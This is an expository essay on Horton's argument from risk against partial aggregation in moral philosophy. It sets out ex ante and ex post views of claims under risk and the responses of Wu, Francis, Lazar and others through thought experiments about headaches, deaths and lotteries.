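# Horton's argument from risk against partial aggregation

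## Partial aggregation and two ways of applying it to risk

Partial aggregation, also called limited aggregation, is a position in moral philosophy about whom to help when helping everyone is impossible. It holds that many lesser harms can together outweigh one grave harm when each of them is close to it in size, but that no number of trivial harms can. Its appeal comes largely from how many people judge two cases. If an agent can save either one person from death or a large enough number of others from paralysis, they think the agent should save the others. If the others face only a migraine, they think no number is large enough. *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) argues from cases of risk that no adequate moral view of this kind exists.

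Two simpler views each give the same answer to both questions. On full aggregation, enough small harms to different people can always outweigh one grave harm, so both answers are yes. Utilitarianism is the best-known example, but Alex Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, points out that standard theories that give extra weight to the worse off or count inequality as bad are also fully aggregative. On these theories, it just takes more migraines to outweigh the grave harm. On non-aggregation, harms to different people never add up and the strongest individual claim decides, so both answers are no. One drawback, which Francis (2024) notes in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, is that a non-aggregationist cannot prefer sparing a million people a broken left leg to sparing one person two broken legs.

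Partial aggregation is the view that many people's lesser harms can together outweigh one person's greater harm if the lesser harms are serious enough, but not if they are trivial by comparison. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list, which used paraplegia and a day's mild headache as the lesser harms. Of the respondents, 63.9% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the greater harm but that no number of headaches could, 31.2% said that neither could, and 4.1% said that both could. Voorhoeve warns that people with an interest in aggregation were probably overrepresented, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public.

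This debate is mostly about what an agent ought to do rather than which outcome is better. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) separates the two questions. Someone can grant that a vast number of minor harms would be a worse outcome than one death and still hold that the agent must prevent the death.

### The Aggregate Relevant Claims View

The most influential version of partial aggregation is Aggregate Relevant Claims, which Voorhoeve named in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). It builds on earlier work by Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon and works in four steps.

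1. Each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more that person would gain from help, and also the worse off that person would be without it.
2. Claims compete when the agent cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough next to the strongest claim competing with it. Otherwise it is irrelevant and drops out.
4. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

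Suppose a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against paralysis 40, a claim against losing a finger 12 and a claim against a migraine 1. Suppose also that a claim is relevant when it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim.

If one person faces death and two face paralysis, all the claims are relevant, since each paralysis claim is 40 and the cut-off is 25. The agent should save the one, because 100 is more than 80. A third person facing paralysis brings the sum to 120, and the agent should now save the three. If a million people face migraines instead of paralysis, the sum that counts is zero because each migraine claim is below the cut-off, even though the raw sum is 1,000,000, ten thousand times the claim against death.

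Because relevance depends on what else is at stake, adding an option that the agent will not take can, oddly, change what the agent should do. A finger claim, at 12, is relevant to paralysis (cut-off 10) but not to death (cut-off 25). If the agent must choose between saving three people from paralysis and saving eleven from the loss of a finger, the agent should save the eleven, whose claims total 132 against 120. If there is also a third option, saving one person from death, the finger claims become irrelevant and the agent should save the three from paralysis.

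Critics including Alastair Norcross, Derek Parfit and John Halstead treat this as a serious defect. Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality has the same structure. You may decline to give your spare room to an asylum seeker, because giving it would go beyond duty. But if a friend to whom you once promised the room asks for it, you may no longer keep it empty, though you may still give it to the asylum seeker. The promise matters partly because it rules out some options, and on Voorhoeve's view so does a claim to life. The analogy seems fair as far as it goes, but the reversal remains unattractive even if the analogy makes it defensible.

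Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, observes that the third step is ambiguous for groups with mixed claims, because "the strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim on the other side or the strongest claim anywhere in the choice. Suppose two people facing the loss of a finger are added to each side of the earlier choice between one death and three paralyses. On the first reading, the two added to the side of the death compete only with paralysis, so their claims count and that side rises to 124. The two added to the other side compete with a death, so their claims don't count and that side stays at 120. Adding the same claims to both sides has therefore reversed the verdict. The second reading avoids this result, but Tomlin argues that it has other counterintuitive implications. Voorhoeve's formulation sets such cases aside by assuming that the claims to any one option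 are either all relevant or all irrelevant.

### The separateness of persons

The usual justification for disregarding some claims appeals to the separateness of persons, the idea that each person has their own life and no larger being lives all of them. Francis explains that if the agent lets the migraines happen, many people have a migraine but nobody suffers anything worse, whereas if the agent lets the death happen, someone loses everything. No one suffers the sum of the migraines, so weighing that sum against a death means comparing a real person's loss with a loss that nobody bears.

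Taken alone, this reasoning would also rule out adding up three people's paralyses, since nobody suffers the sum of those either. But partial aggregationists want those claims to count together. Voorhoeve therefore treats the separateness of persons as one of two demands. The other is that everyone's well-being matters equally, which gives a reason to count each further claim. The relevance test is meant to settle how far an agent may depart from the first demand to meet the second.

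The test relies on the partiality that people may permissibly show towards themselves. A person about to become paraplegic might be able to use their own resources either to prevent this or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but most people think it is not required. A person facing only a headache, however, must save the stranger. On Voorhoeve's proposal, a claim is relevant exactly when its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim if only those two claims were at stake. Since a person could not permissibly put their headache ahead of a stranger's life, everyone involved, including each headache sufferer, has to agree that saving the life comes first.

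Halstead objects that this is an ad hoc modification designed to deliver the wanted verdicts. Voorhoeve answers that principles and case judgments may legitimately support each other, and that the line between permissible and impermissible self-concern exists independently of the aggregation debate. This reply helps, but the cut-off still rests on intuitions, and people who accept the general approach disagree about them. In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve criticizes Kamm's judgment that even 10,000 people's claims to a cure for paraplegia cannot jointly outweigh one person's claim to life, finding it absurd that a health service would have to act on it.

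### Claims under risk

So far we have assumed that the agent knows who will suffer what, and Voorhoeve explicitly limits the view to such decisions. This limitation matters because the first step measures a person's claim by how much they would gain from help, and someone who faces a small chance of death might gain a whole life or nothing. Until we specify how strong such claims are, we can't compare them in the third step or add them up in the fourth.

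Partial aggregation can't plausibly ignore probability. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, which considers five ways of extending partial aggregation to risk, Lazar remarks that it would be absurd to give the slight chance of killing somebody on a drive to the shops the same weight as a certain death. There are two standard views of how to discount for probability.

On the ex ante view, the strength of each person's claim depends on that person's own prospects. A small risk of death is a small expected loss, so it gives a weak claim. On the ex post view, the strength of claims depends on the harms that will result. If somebody is sure to die, there is a strong claim against that death, even if nobody knows who will die.

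The two ways of applying partial aggregation to risk differ in a simple lottery case. A machine will kill one of a million people, picked at random, unless an agent switches it off. The agent can instead save a known patient from certain paralysis, but cannot do both. The patient is an identified victim, a known person facing near-certain harm. Whoever the machine picks is a statistical victim, someone who turns out to suffer a harm that many people each had a small risk of suffering.

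On the ex ante view, each of the million people has a claim of 100 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0001. The patient's claim is 40, which puts the cut-off for relevance at 10. The million claims are therefore all irrelevant, and the agent should help the patient. Together they would sum to 100, which is more than the patient's 40, but irrelevant claims are not added together. On the ex post view, the agent can foresee that one person will die and counts that person's claim at its full strength of 100. This outweighs the patient's claim, so the agent should switch the machine off. Both views use the same probabilities and harms, but only the ex ante view discounts claims because the agent doesn't know who the victim will be.

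The main defenders of the ex ante and ex post views are, respectively, Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, and Michael Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*. Much of the debate takes place within contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is right only if it is justifiable to each person it affects. Rüger (2020), who defends an ex post approach in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, reports that Scanlon began with ex post reasoning and later moved to the ex ante view, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

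Otsuka and Francis disagree about who has the strong claim in the lottery. As *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) presents Otsuka's view, the claim belongs to the victim, who will be an actual person. The agent's ignorance of the victim's name is no reason to discount the death, and nobody has to invent a collective being that suffers it. The migraines are different because no single person ever bears their total. Francis thinks this answer fails. Each of the million people faces a one-in-a-million risk, and each would have only a weak claim if the machine threatened that person alone. If the presence of the others can turn a weak claim into a strong one, the agent is no longer assessing claims person by person, which was the point of appealing to the separateness of persons.

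Steuwer takes an intermediate position. Suppose a toxin will kill the one person among the million who has a certain genetic predisposition. Who will die is already settled, although nobody knows who it is, and Steuwer argues that this person can object to a certain death even from an ex ante standpoint. If the machine instead picks its victim genuinely by chance, no particular person faces certain death when the agent decides, and Steuwer sides with the standard ex ante view.

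Both views have awkward consequences. In Francis's case against the ex ante view, an agent can either save one known Californian or stop a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's risk is one in ten thousand, which is too small to be relevant, so the agent should apparently save the Californian and let 800 people die. Frick accepts that the ex ante view cannot be the whole of morality and adds a second kind of reason, based on how much good an act does rather than on individuals' claims. Francis replies that these extra reasons must themselves permit aggregating deaths but forbid aggregating headaches against a death. A theory that met this requirement would already be a full account of partial aggregation under risk, and the ex ante part would add little to it.

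The ex post view has trouble with risks that are in everyone's interest. Suppose that vaccinating a hundred million children against a serious but non-fatal disease carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for each child. The vaccine improves every child's prospects, but some child will almost certainly die, and the ex post view seems to count that death as a decisive objection to vaccinating. A defender might say that people who stand to benefit overall from a policy would waive their claims against its risks, or that what finally happens to the children matters more than their prospects beforehand. Francis regards this objection to the ex post view as persuasive but not decisive.

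Now suppose that no death is guaranteed, because each of the million people faces an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. The chance that at least one dies is about 63%, that at least two die about 26%, and that at least three die about 8%. Some ex post theorists would treat this case quite differently from the lottery, because the agent can no longer be sure of a victim. Steuwer objects that a guarantee cannot matter so much, since a minute chance that the machine jams would remove it from the lottery too. Steuwer suggests that ex post theorists would do better to rank the possible victims from worst off downwards and discount each one's claim by the chance that the harm does not occur. With the numbers used above, the claims are roughly 63, 26, 8 and so on. The first two are relevant to the patient's claim of 40 and add up to 89, so the agent should still protect the million.

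## Horton's argument and the two verdicts it starts from

The problems described so far affect particular versions of partial aggregation, but Horton's argument is meant to apply to every version. Partial aggregationists typically accept a tiny risk of death to cure a headache, but they refuse to accept a certain death to cure any number of headaches. Horton argues that enough tiny risks amount to a certain death.

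The argument uses three cases. Wu restates them in *Aggregation and Reductio* with slight changes, removing a villain who might distort people's intuitions. Wu's cases involve "a zillion" people, a number this report calls N and sets at one billion.

In the single choice, one person has a headache. An agent can cure it by snapping their fingers, but snapping carries a one-in-N chance that some other person will die.

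In the mass choice, N people have headaches. Snapping cures all of them, but one random member of a separate group of N people will then die.

In the series, the agent walks down a corridor with N rooms on each side. Each room on the left holds a person with a headache, each room on the right holds somebody else, and there is a button between each pair of rooms. Pressing a button cures the headache on the left and gives the person on the right one ticket in an N-ticket lottery. After the agent has passed all the rooms, one ticket is drawn at random, and if someone holds it, that person dies.

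People have no direct intuition about the series as a whole, but it connects the other two cases:

1. In the single choice, the agent may snap.
2. In the mass choice, the agent may not snap.
3. Pressing any one button has the same effect as snapping in the single choice: it cures one headache and gives one other person a one-in-N chance of death. So if the agent may snap in the single choice, the agent may press each button.
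4. If the agent may press each button, the agent may press all of them.
5. Pressing all the buttons has the same effect as snapping in the mass choice: it cures N headaches and kills one random person out of N. So if the agent may press all the buttons, the agent may snap in the mass choice.
6. From 1, 3, 4 and 5, the agent may snap in the mass choice. This contradicts 2.

Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 has to reject at least one of steps 3 to 5, the series principles. Horton also gives a version of the argument that uses requirements instead of permissions: if the agent must snap in the single choice, then the agent must press each button, and so must snap in the mass choice. This version needs a stronger claim about the single choice, but it also works against someone who thinks only that the agent may refrain in the mass choice.

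Step 5 depends on all the buttons sharing a single lottery. If each button instead set off its own independent one-in-N risk, the chance of at least one death after N presses would be 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or only about 63%. A partial aggregationist could then deny that pressing every button is equivalent to the mass choice, where a death is certain. With a single draw, only one ticket can come up, so the chances add. Each press raises the probability of a death by exactly one in N, and N presses raise it to 1, although no individual's risk ever exceeds one in N.

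### Earlier arguments and Horton's conclusion

Before Horton, Norcross (1998) also argued by comparing one death with many small risks of death. *Great harms from small benefits grow* starts from two comparisons. One person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and five million people running that risk is better than all of them having a headache for a day. If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million such headaches. The first comparison is plausible because about five of the five million would be expected to die, and the second because people sensibly accept a small risk of dying when they drive to the pharmacy for painkillers.

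Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, observes that many non-consequentialists will reject this inference because they don't think a ranking of outcomes settles what an agent may do. Dougherty therefore argues about permissions instead. Suppose a poisoned person will have a headache and then die unless the agent brings one of two antidotes. One is certain to save the person's life but leaves the headache. The other prevents both the headache and the death, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If the agent may bring the chancy antidote once, it seems the agent may bring it to each person in a long sequence. If the sequence is long enough, about one person in every billion will almost certainly die so that the others are spared headaches.

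Dougherty's argument involves independent risks, so it needs the extra premise that if it is wrong to bring about a distribution of benefits and deaths, it is also wrong to make that distribution nearly certain. Horton doesn't need this premise because his cases use a single draw. His cases also give the headache and the risk to different people, so nobody can defend the risk as being in the interests of the person who faces it. Dougherty concludes only that the judgments are inconsistent and doesn't say which to give up.

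*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* concludes that the only plausible response is to accept full aggregation. Rejecting all aggregation would not help, because neither verdict about snapping relies on adding up claims. In *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017), Horton had already argued against a leading non-aggregative principle, that an agent should minimize the strongest individual complaint. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, this principle has implausible implications in cases of risk, and Horton considers both ex ante and ex post ways of applying it.

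Full aggregation avoids the contradiction. Suppose, as before, that a death has a strength of 100 and a headache a strength of 1. In the single choice, a full aggregationist who goes by expected harm compares 1 with 100/N. In the mass choice, they compare N with 100. The second comparison is the first multiplied by N, so they must reach the same verdict in both cases. If N is one billion, the verdict is that the agent should snap. The full aggregationist must therefore accept that a billion headaches outweigh a death.

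### May the agent run the tiny risk?

The argument depends on the verdict that the agent may snap in the single choice. Wu defends it by pointing out that people routinely expose others to tiny chances of death to help someone, for instance by driving to fetch them aspirin, and that such help is sometimes required. Lazar thinks a driver may run such a risk even for popcorn and chocolate.

The risk in the single choice is also smaller than risks people already accept. Francis cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, and some of the victims are pedestrians. Even if only one victim in ten were a pedestrian, an average trip would impose about ten times the risk on pedestrians that the agent imposes by snapping. Anyone who still finds one in a billion too high can choose a larger N, since the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

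The comparison with driving is imperfect because most pedestrians benefit from living in a society where people may drive, whereas the stranger in the single choice gets nothing in return. This might partly explain why driving is permissible. But it would be odd to forbid the trip for aspirin because one pedestrian on the route has never benefited from cars. It is therefore hard to believe that reciprocity is the whole explanation, and the verdict on the single choice looks secure.

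### May the agent let one random person die?

The verdict on the mass choice is more open to dispute. Ex post theorists accept it because somebody is sure to die. They must therefore find fault with the series principles. Ex ante theorists can reject the verdict itself.

On the ex ante view, each of the billion people at risk has a claim of only 100/N, or 0.0000001. That is far too weak to be relevant next to a headache sufferer's claim of 1, so the agent should snap. The ex ante view also permits snapping in the single choice, so there is no contradiction.

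Francis summarizes Horton's two objections to this reply. The first is that it would be bizarre to save an identified person rather than prevent any number of trivial harms, yet prevent the trivial harms when the person who will die is a statistical victim. The second is that such a view loses the intuition behind partial aggregation, since people who think that no number of headaches can outweigh a death don't seem to be thinking only of identified victims.

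Francis answers the charge of bizarreness by arguing that an identified person who is certain to die without help has a powerful complaint against being abandoned, while nobody has such a complaint when someone will die but each person's risk is tiny. He supports this with what he calls the individualist restriction on claims, according to which the strength and relevance of a person's claim can't depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with, provided there is at least one, or on whether the agent can satisfy it together with other people's claims.

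Three lotteries show how the restriction works. Each has 100 million tickets, and the holder of the drawn ticket dies. The agent can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger.

- In the fair lottery, 99 million people hold one ticket each.
- In the unfair lottery, one person, Ted, holds 99 million tickets.
- In the single-person lottery, one person, Bill, holds one ticket and nobody holds the rest.

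The chance of a death is 99% in both the fair and the unfair lottery, so ex post theorists treat them alike and say that the agent must stop both. This means that the broken fingers are irrelevant in both cases. But in the single-person lottery, the agent may surely prevent the broken fingers, since people may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the small risk to pedestrians. The fingers are therefore relevant in that case. Yet each participant in the fair lottery faces exactly the same risk as Bill faces in the single-person lottery. If the fingers are relevant against Bill's claim but irrelevant against 99 million claims just like it, then their relevance depends on the number of claims, which the restriction rules out.

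Otsuka's answer, that the strong claim belongs to whoever will actually die, faces a problem here. Suppose Bill holds the fatal ticket, although nobody knows it, and would hold the same ticket in the fair lottery. If he has a strong claim even when he is the only participant, then what the agent may do depends on a fact the agent can't know, and the theory gives no usable guidance. If he has a strong claim only when millions of others take part, then the strength of his claim depends on the other participants.

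An ex post theorist could try to satisfy the restriction by testing relevance separately for each possible draw and then weighting the results by probability. Francis rejects this too, because in the unfair lottery the agent would have to let Ted face a 99% chance of death. In the 1% of draws where Ted survives, no death competes with the broken fingers, so they all count. Even if a broken finger has a strength of only 1, the fingers contribute 0.01 × 99,000,000, or 990,000, against 99 for Ted's death.

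This is a serious challenge to the ex post view, but it is only as plausible as the restriction it relies on. Someone who is sure that the agent may not snap in the mass choice can treat that as a reason to reject the restriction. Francis concedes this, but says that opponents of full aggregation would then need a new justification for their position, since the separateness of persons seems to matter precisely because it requires the agent to assess claims one at a time.

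To answer the objection about lost intuitions, Francis uses the example of in-flight entertainment systems, whose production causes some air pollution. One estimate puts deaths from air pollution at about 3.3 million worldwide in 2015, and the systems account for roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that production must stop, even though watching a film on a plane is trivial next to a life. Francis thinks the case for stopping would seem much stronger if production instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year. If so, people's intuitions distinguish between identified and statistical deaths, and a view that forbids trading lives for trivial benefits only when the victims are identified still captures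 something people believe.

The example probably shows that people react differently to the two cases, but it is less clear why. The second case identifies the victims, but it also replaces diffuse pollution from countless sources with a single leak whose effect can be traced. People may also tolerate the pollution because they have never thought of it as killing anyone. In the mass choice, however, the agent knows that this snap will kill someone. Francis accepts that some people will still find it implausible to let a random person die to prevent trivial harms.

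### The problem of statistical lives

Even if the ex ante view's verdict on the mass choice is acceptable, the view has a problem when lives are at stake on both sides, as in the choice between one known Californian and 800 unknown New Yorkers. In Francis's more extreme version, a lottery will kill one trillion out of a quintillion people on other planets, and the agent can either stop it or save the Californian's left hand. Each person in the lottery has only a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is presumably irrelevant next to the certain loss of a hand. So the ex ante view seems to favour saving the hand over saving a trillion lives.

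Steuwer defends the ex ante verdict in the New York case, provided that the lottery is genuinely chancy. Francis reports two arguments. The first is that preferring the statistical lives, together with other plausible claims, leads to cyclic moral preferences. The second is that describing the choice as one in which 800 people die begs the question, because the ex ante theorist sees eight million people who each face a small risk. Francis replies that partial aggregation produces cycles even without risk, and that both descriptions are true, so it is fair to appeal to either. The second reply seems right, and the ex ante theorist still has to explain why 800 foreseeable deaths should matter so little.

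Frick doesn't try to explain them away. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) reports his example of a trapped miner. The money for the rescue could instead cut other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, that would save two lives in expectation, and Frick would still rescue the trapped miner. With 1,000, it would save twenty, and Frick concedes that at some such number the ex ante view goes too far. His second kind of reason, based on how much good an act does, can then be enough to justify helping the larger group.

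Lazar points out that simply adding up these further reasons would sometimes favour preventing headaches over preventing deaths, and Frick accepts that they can't be combined that way. The difficulty is especially clear in the mass choice, where a simple sum of well-being favours curing the billion headaches. Francis argued that if the further reasons avoided this result, the ex ante part of the theory would have little role.

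Rüger objects that the pluralist reply is also ad hoc, since ex post theorists could equally appeal to well-being whenever their own view gave an unwelcome answer. He adds a case in which appealing to well-being wouldn't help Frick anyway. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which are made of reinforced glass. The agent must let the villain fire either at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 reinforced boxes, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurements. On a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), the disfigurements leave each of them at 9.5.

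If everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists say that the agent should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, the agent should now let the person in the ordinary box die. Simply summing well-being gives the same verdict. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter.

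Frick could reply that every hostage would want the agent to choose this way. Steuwer's version of the ex ante view avoids the result, because it is already settled who is in the ordinary box, and that person can object to a certain death. Neither response applies straightforwardly to the mass choice. The people at risk there gain nothing from the snap, so they wouldn't ask for it. And if the victim is picked by genuine chance, Steuwer's view doesn't give anyone a claim against certain death.

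Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues against using the same model of risk for every case. On this view, the agent should use the ex ante model when the people who might turn out to have conflicting claims have a duty to waive them for the sake of others, and the ex post model when there is a known conflict and no such duty. This could support both of Horton's starting verdicts. The stranger in the single choice plausibly has a duty to accept a one-in-a-billion risk to relieve somebody else's headache, while nobody has a duty to die so that others can avoid headaches. The series is harder to classify, because pressing each button resembles the single choice, but pressing all of them has the same result as the mass choice.

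## From many permissible choices to one forbidden outcome

Partial aggregationists who keep both starting verdicts must reject one of steps 3 to 5 of Horton's argument, and Wu identifies the general principle behind each step. The equivalence principle (step 3) treats each choice in the series like the single choice. Under the sequence principle (step 4), an agent who may make each choice may make all of them. Under the outcome principle (step 5), an agent who may carry out the whole series may choose its outcome when that outcome is available all at once.

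One objection to the equivalence principle is that one press almost certainly harms nobody, while a billion presses kill someone. Derek Parfit held that we can usually ignore a tiny chance, but not when we will take it a very large number of times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake. If you leave home and wonder whether you left the gas on, whether you should go back depends on the risk and the inconvenience that day, not on what you did last week or will do next month. If the conveniences together are not worth the risks together, then no single convenience was worth its risk.

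Dougherty limits this argument to statistically independent risks, and the risks in the corridor aren't independent, because only one ticket can win. But each press adds the same one-in-a-billion risk for a new person, however many buttons the agent has already pressed, so the reasoning seems to apply here too. The last step is more doubtful, because the two sides dispute whether different people's headaches add up in the way one person's conveniences plausibly do.

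### The same conflict without risk

Wu shows that the principles create a problem for partial aggregation even when nobody faces a risk. Suppose an agent should save twenty arms rather than one life, and twenty fingers rather than one arm, but should save one life rather than any number of fingers. Partial aggregationists can substitute their own numbers without affecting the argument. The agent faces three rescues on six islands, and knows about all three in advance.

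| Day | First option | Second option | Required rescue, taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives (island A) | 40 arms (island D) | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms (island B) | 1,600 fingers (island E) | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers (island C) | 1 life (island F) | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening the agent has saved 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. On the other three islands, the agent could have saved 2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as many of each. If the agent faced a single choice between the two totals, any plausible form of partial aggregation would require saving the larger one. But the daily verdicts and the three principles together imply that the agent may choose the smaller one.

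A full aggregationist avoids this contradiction by rejecting Wednesday's verdict. If twenty arms outweigh a life and twenty fingers outweigh an arm, then 400 fingers outweigh a life, so the agent should save the 3,200 fingers that day. Ex ante theorists can't escape the contradiction as they escaped Horton's, because every harm here is certain. To remain partial aggregationists, they too must reject at least one of the series principles.

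Wu takes the daily verdicts from Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018), which poses a dilemma for partial aggregation. Either a winning group can lose after both sides gain claims, even if it gains more claims than its rival and they are at least as strong, or two winning groups can lose when they merge. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) replies that partial aggregationists can avoid the first result and accept the second. Suppose the agent should save five people's limbs rather than one life, and should save 1,000 fingers rather than save 100 people from paraplegia. If the agent must choose between saving the life and the 100 people or saving the limbs and the fingers, Hart would save the life and the 100 people. Hart matches each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side, so the limbs now compete with the paraplegias. Nothing is left to outweigh the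 death, because the fingers are irrelevant to it.

### Other cases in which the principles fail

Wu argues that other things, such as parity, also conflict with these principles, not just partial aggregation. Two things are on a par when a person prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if one became slightly better.

Suppose coffee and tea are on a par for you, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't make you prefer it to the other. On Monday you can have coffee and a dollar, or tea. On Tuesday you can have tea and a dollar, or coffee. You don't care which drink you have on which day. Considered separately, choosing tea on Monday is fine, and so is choosing coffee on Tuesday. By the three principles, you may then choose a tea and a coffee over a tea, a coffee and two dollars. But you prefer more money to less, so that choice makes no sense.

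This example targets the version of Horton's argument that infers permissions from permissions. The version that infers requirements from requirements conflicts with personal prerogatives, the limits on what morality can demand of someone. Plausibly, you must accept one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, yet you may refuse decades of pain no matter how many people it would help. Reaching decades of pain takes hundreds of millions of one-second choices, whereas Wu's sequence of 20,000 seconds lasts about five and a half hours, but the structure is the same.

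Wu also sets out a version that starts from the claim that the agent must snap in the single choice and concludes only that the agent may snap in the mass choice. This version conflicts with cyclical preferences, as in Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A machine gives shocks at levels from 0 to 1,000, and you receive $10,000 for each step up. You should take each step because it barely changes the pain, but you shouldn't accept excruciating pain for $10 million.

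These examples don't support Wu equally well. Wu concedes that cyclical preferences are much more controversial than partial aggregation, so an opponent could reject both and keep the principles that lead from requirements to a permission. Those principles are all Horton needs, provided that the agent must snap in the single choice. Wu answers that accepting one set of principles while rejecting the others looks ad hoc, but there may be a good reason to treat them differently. Separate permissions often don't combine. For example, an employee may miss any one meeting but not every meeting. It is harder to find everyday cases in which someone must do each of several things but isn't permitted to do them all.

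### Two perspectives on choices over time

More broadly, Wu thinks the problem is that the principles combine two ways of choosing over time. On the immediate perspective, an agent compares the effects of the options available now, including their effects on which options will be available later. On the planning perspective, an agent compares the outcomes of all available sequences of choices and follows a sequence that leads to one of the best outcomes.

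The equivalence principle fits the immediate perspective, because it assesses each press separately. The outcome principle fits the planning perspective, because it treats a series as just a way of reaching an outcome. The sequence principle fits both. Anyone who accepts all three must therefore apply both perspectives to the same case. This is usually harmless, because the two perspectives permit the same choices when the number of choices is finite and the agent's preferences don't run in a circle. But the daily verdicts in the islands case run in a circle, from lives to arms to fingers and back to lives.

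On the immediate perspective, the agent should save the 40 arms, then the 1,600 fingers, then the one life. Wu defends this by arguing that, other things being equal, a person's fate gives you a reason to act only if your action affects that person or your later ability to affect them. If you could make David Attenborough's lunch much tastier by snapping your fingers next Sunday, that would give you no reason to do anything on Monday. Likewise, on Monday the people on the other four islands give the agent no reason to choose one rescue over the other. If the agent instead chooses between the two totals at once, the choice affects everyone, so the reasons are different.

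Hart proposes a test that supports the same treatment. It counts several choices as one only if they interact, for example because making one restricts the others. Saving the arms on Monday leaves both of Tuesday's options open, so by this test the agent faces three separate choices.

On the planning perspective, the agent should save the two lives, then the 80 arms, then the 3,200 fingers. Wu only sketches a defence of this. If a friend asks you on Monday to promise not to snap on Sunday, Attenborough's lunch seems to give you some reason to refuse, although promising would change only your later reasons, not the lunch or your power to improve it. Perhaps Monday's rescue also changes the agent's reasons on the following days.

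Horton objects to both perspectives, and Wu adapts the objections to the islands. Against the immediate perspective, suppose that on Monday the agent can also save islands A, B and C all at once, or D, E and F all at once. The agent should now save A, B and C, even though without these extra options the agent had to save D, E and F one day at a time. Horton finds it absurd that someone could be required to make a series of choices but forbidden to bring about its final outcome all at once.

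One objection to the planning perspective involves an agent who has a weak heart and may die after Monday's rescue. On this perspective, the agent should save the 40 arms if Monday's choice is the only one, but the two lives if the agent will live to make all three choices. It seems absurd that the condition of the agent's heart could determine whom to save on Monday.

Wu replies that the objection to each perspective relies on the other perspective. The objection about skipping ahead assumes that only the final outcome matters, and the objection about the weak heart assumes that only the people affected on Monday matter on Monday. Partial aggregationists should therefore decide which perspective is correct, and the objection to it may then no longer be convincing.

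This reply shows that the objections don't refute partial aggregation. But both objections are convincing before one has any theory of choice over time, and a partial aggregationist must still give up at least one of the convictions behind them, while a full aggregationist can keep both. Wu grants that theories without circular preferences are lucky in this respect, but points out that, strictly speaking, they also need an account of which perspective is correct. That is true, but a full aggregationist who gets this wrong will still rescue the right people.

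On the immediate perspective, the agent in the corridor presses all one billion buttons, and someone dies so that others can avoid headaches. The prohibition in the mass choice then applies only to single acts, so an agent could get around it by dividing the act into a billion parts. The planning perspective can preserve the prohibition, but the agent then has to stop at some button that is no different from the one before. Drivers would also need to know roughly how many trips they will make in their lives to know whether they may make this one.

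Even a satisfactory theory of choice over time might not save partial aggregation. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a later draft on Wu's website, argues that we must either always or never add up what happens to different people. Suppose 10^100 people each wait a few extra minutes for a show to start. If this matters enormously, our intuitions about many small harms are unreliable, and we shouldn't trust the intuition that they can't outweigh a life. If it matters little, presumably that is because harms to different people never add up. A partial aggregationist could reply that the delay would be a terrible outcome but still can't justify letting someone die. This reply is consistent, but it requires trusting intuitions about what to do while distrusting closely related intuitions about how much things matter.

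### Lazar's hybrid view

Lazar had already tried to reconcile partial aggregation with repeated small risks. People plant trees beside highways for their looks, even though one of the trees will probably contribute to a fatal crash eventually. Lazar wants to allow series of choices like this while still forbidding an agent to let a known person die in order to prevent headaches.

The view that Lazar prefers combines ex ante and ex post considerations:

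1. Each person's own interest depends on how the choice changes that person's prospects, as on the ex ante view.
2. The competing considerations are the harms that might actually befall people on the other side, as on the ex post view. The agent leaves out harms that are too small to be relevant, discounts the rest by their probability and adds them up.
3. A person has a claim unless the competing harms are so much weightier that the person would have a duty to bear the risk in order to prevent them.
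4. Even when people have claims, the agent should disregard them if the relevant competing harms outweigh them in total.
5. The agent should satisfy the claims that remain. If none remain, the agent may do whatever is best for overall expected well-being.

Suppose one person faces a 90% risk of death, and any number of others each face a 90% risk of a headache. Nobody has a duty to accept a 90% risk of death to prevent headaches, so the first person has a claim to be helped. Each of the others would have a duty to put up with a headache to prevent 0.9 expected deaths, so they have no claim, and the agent must help the first person.

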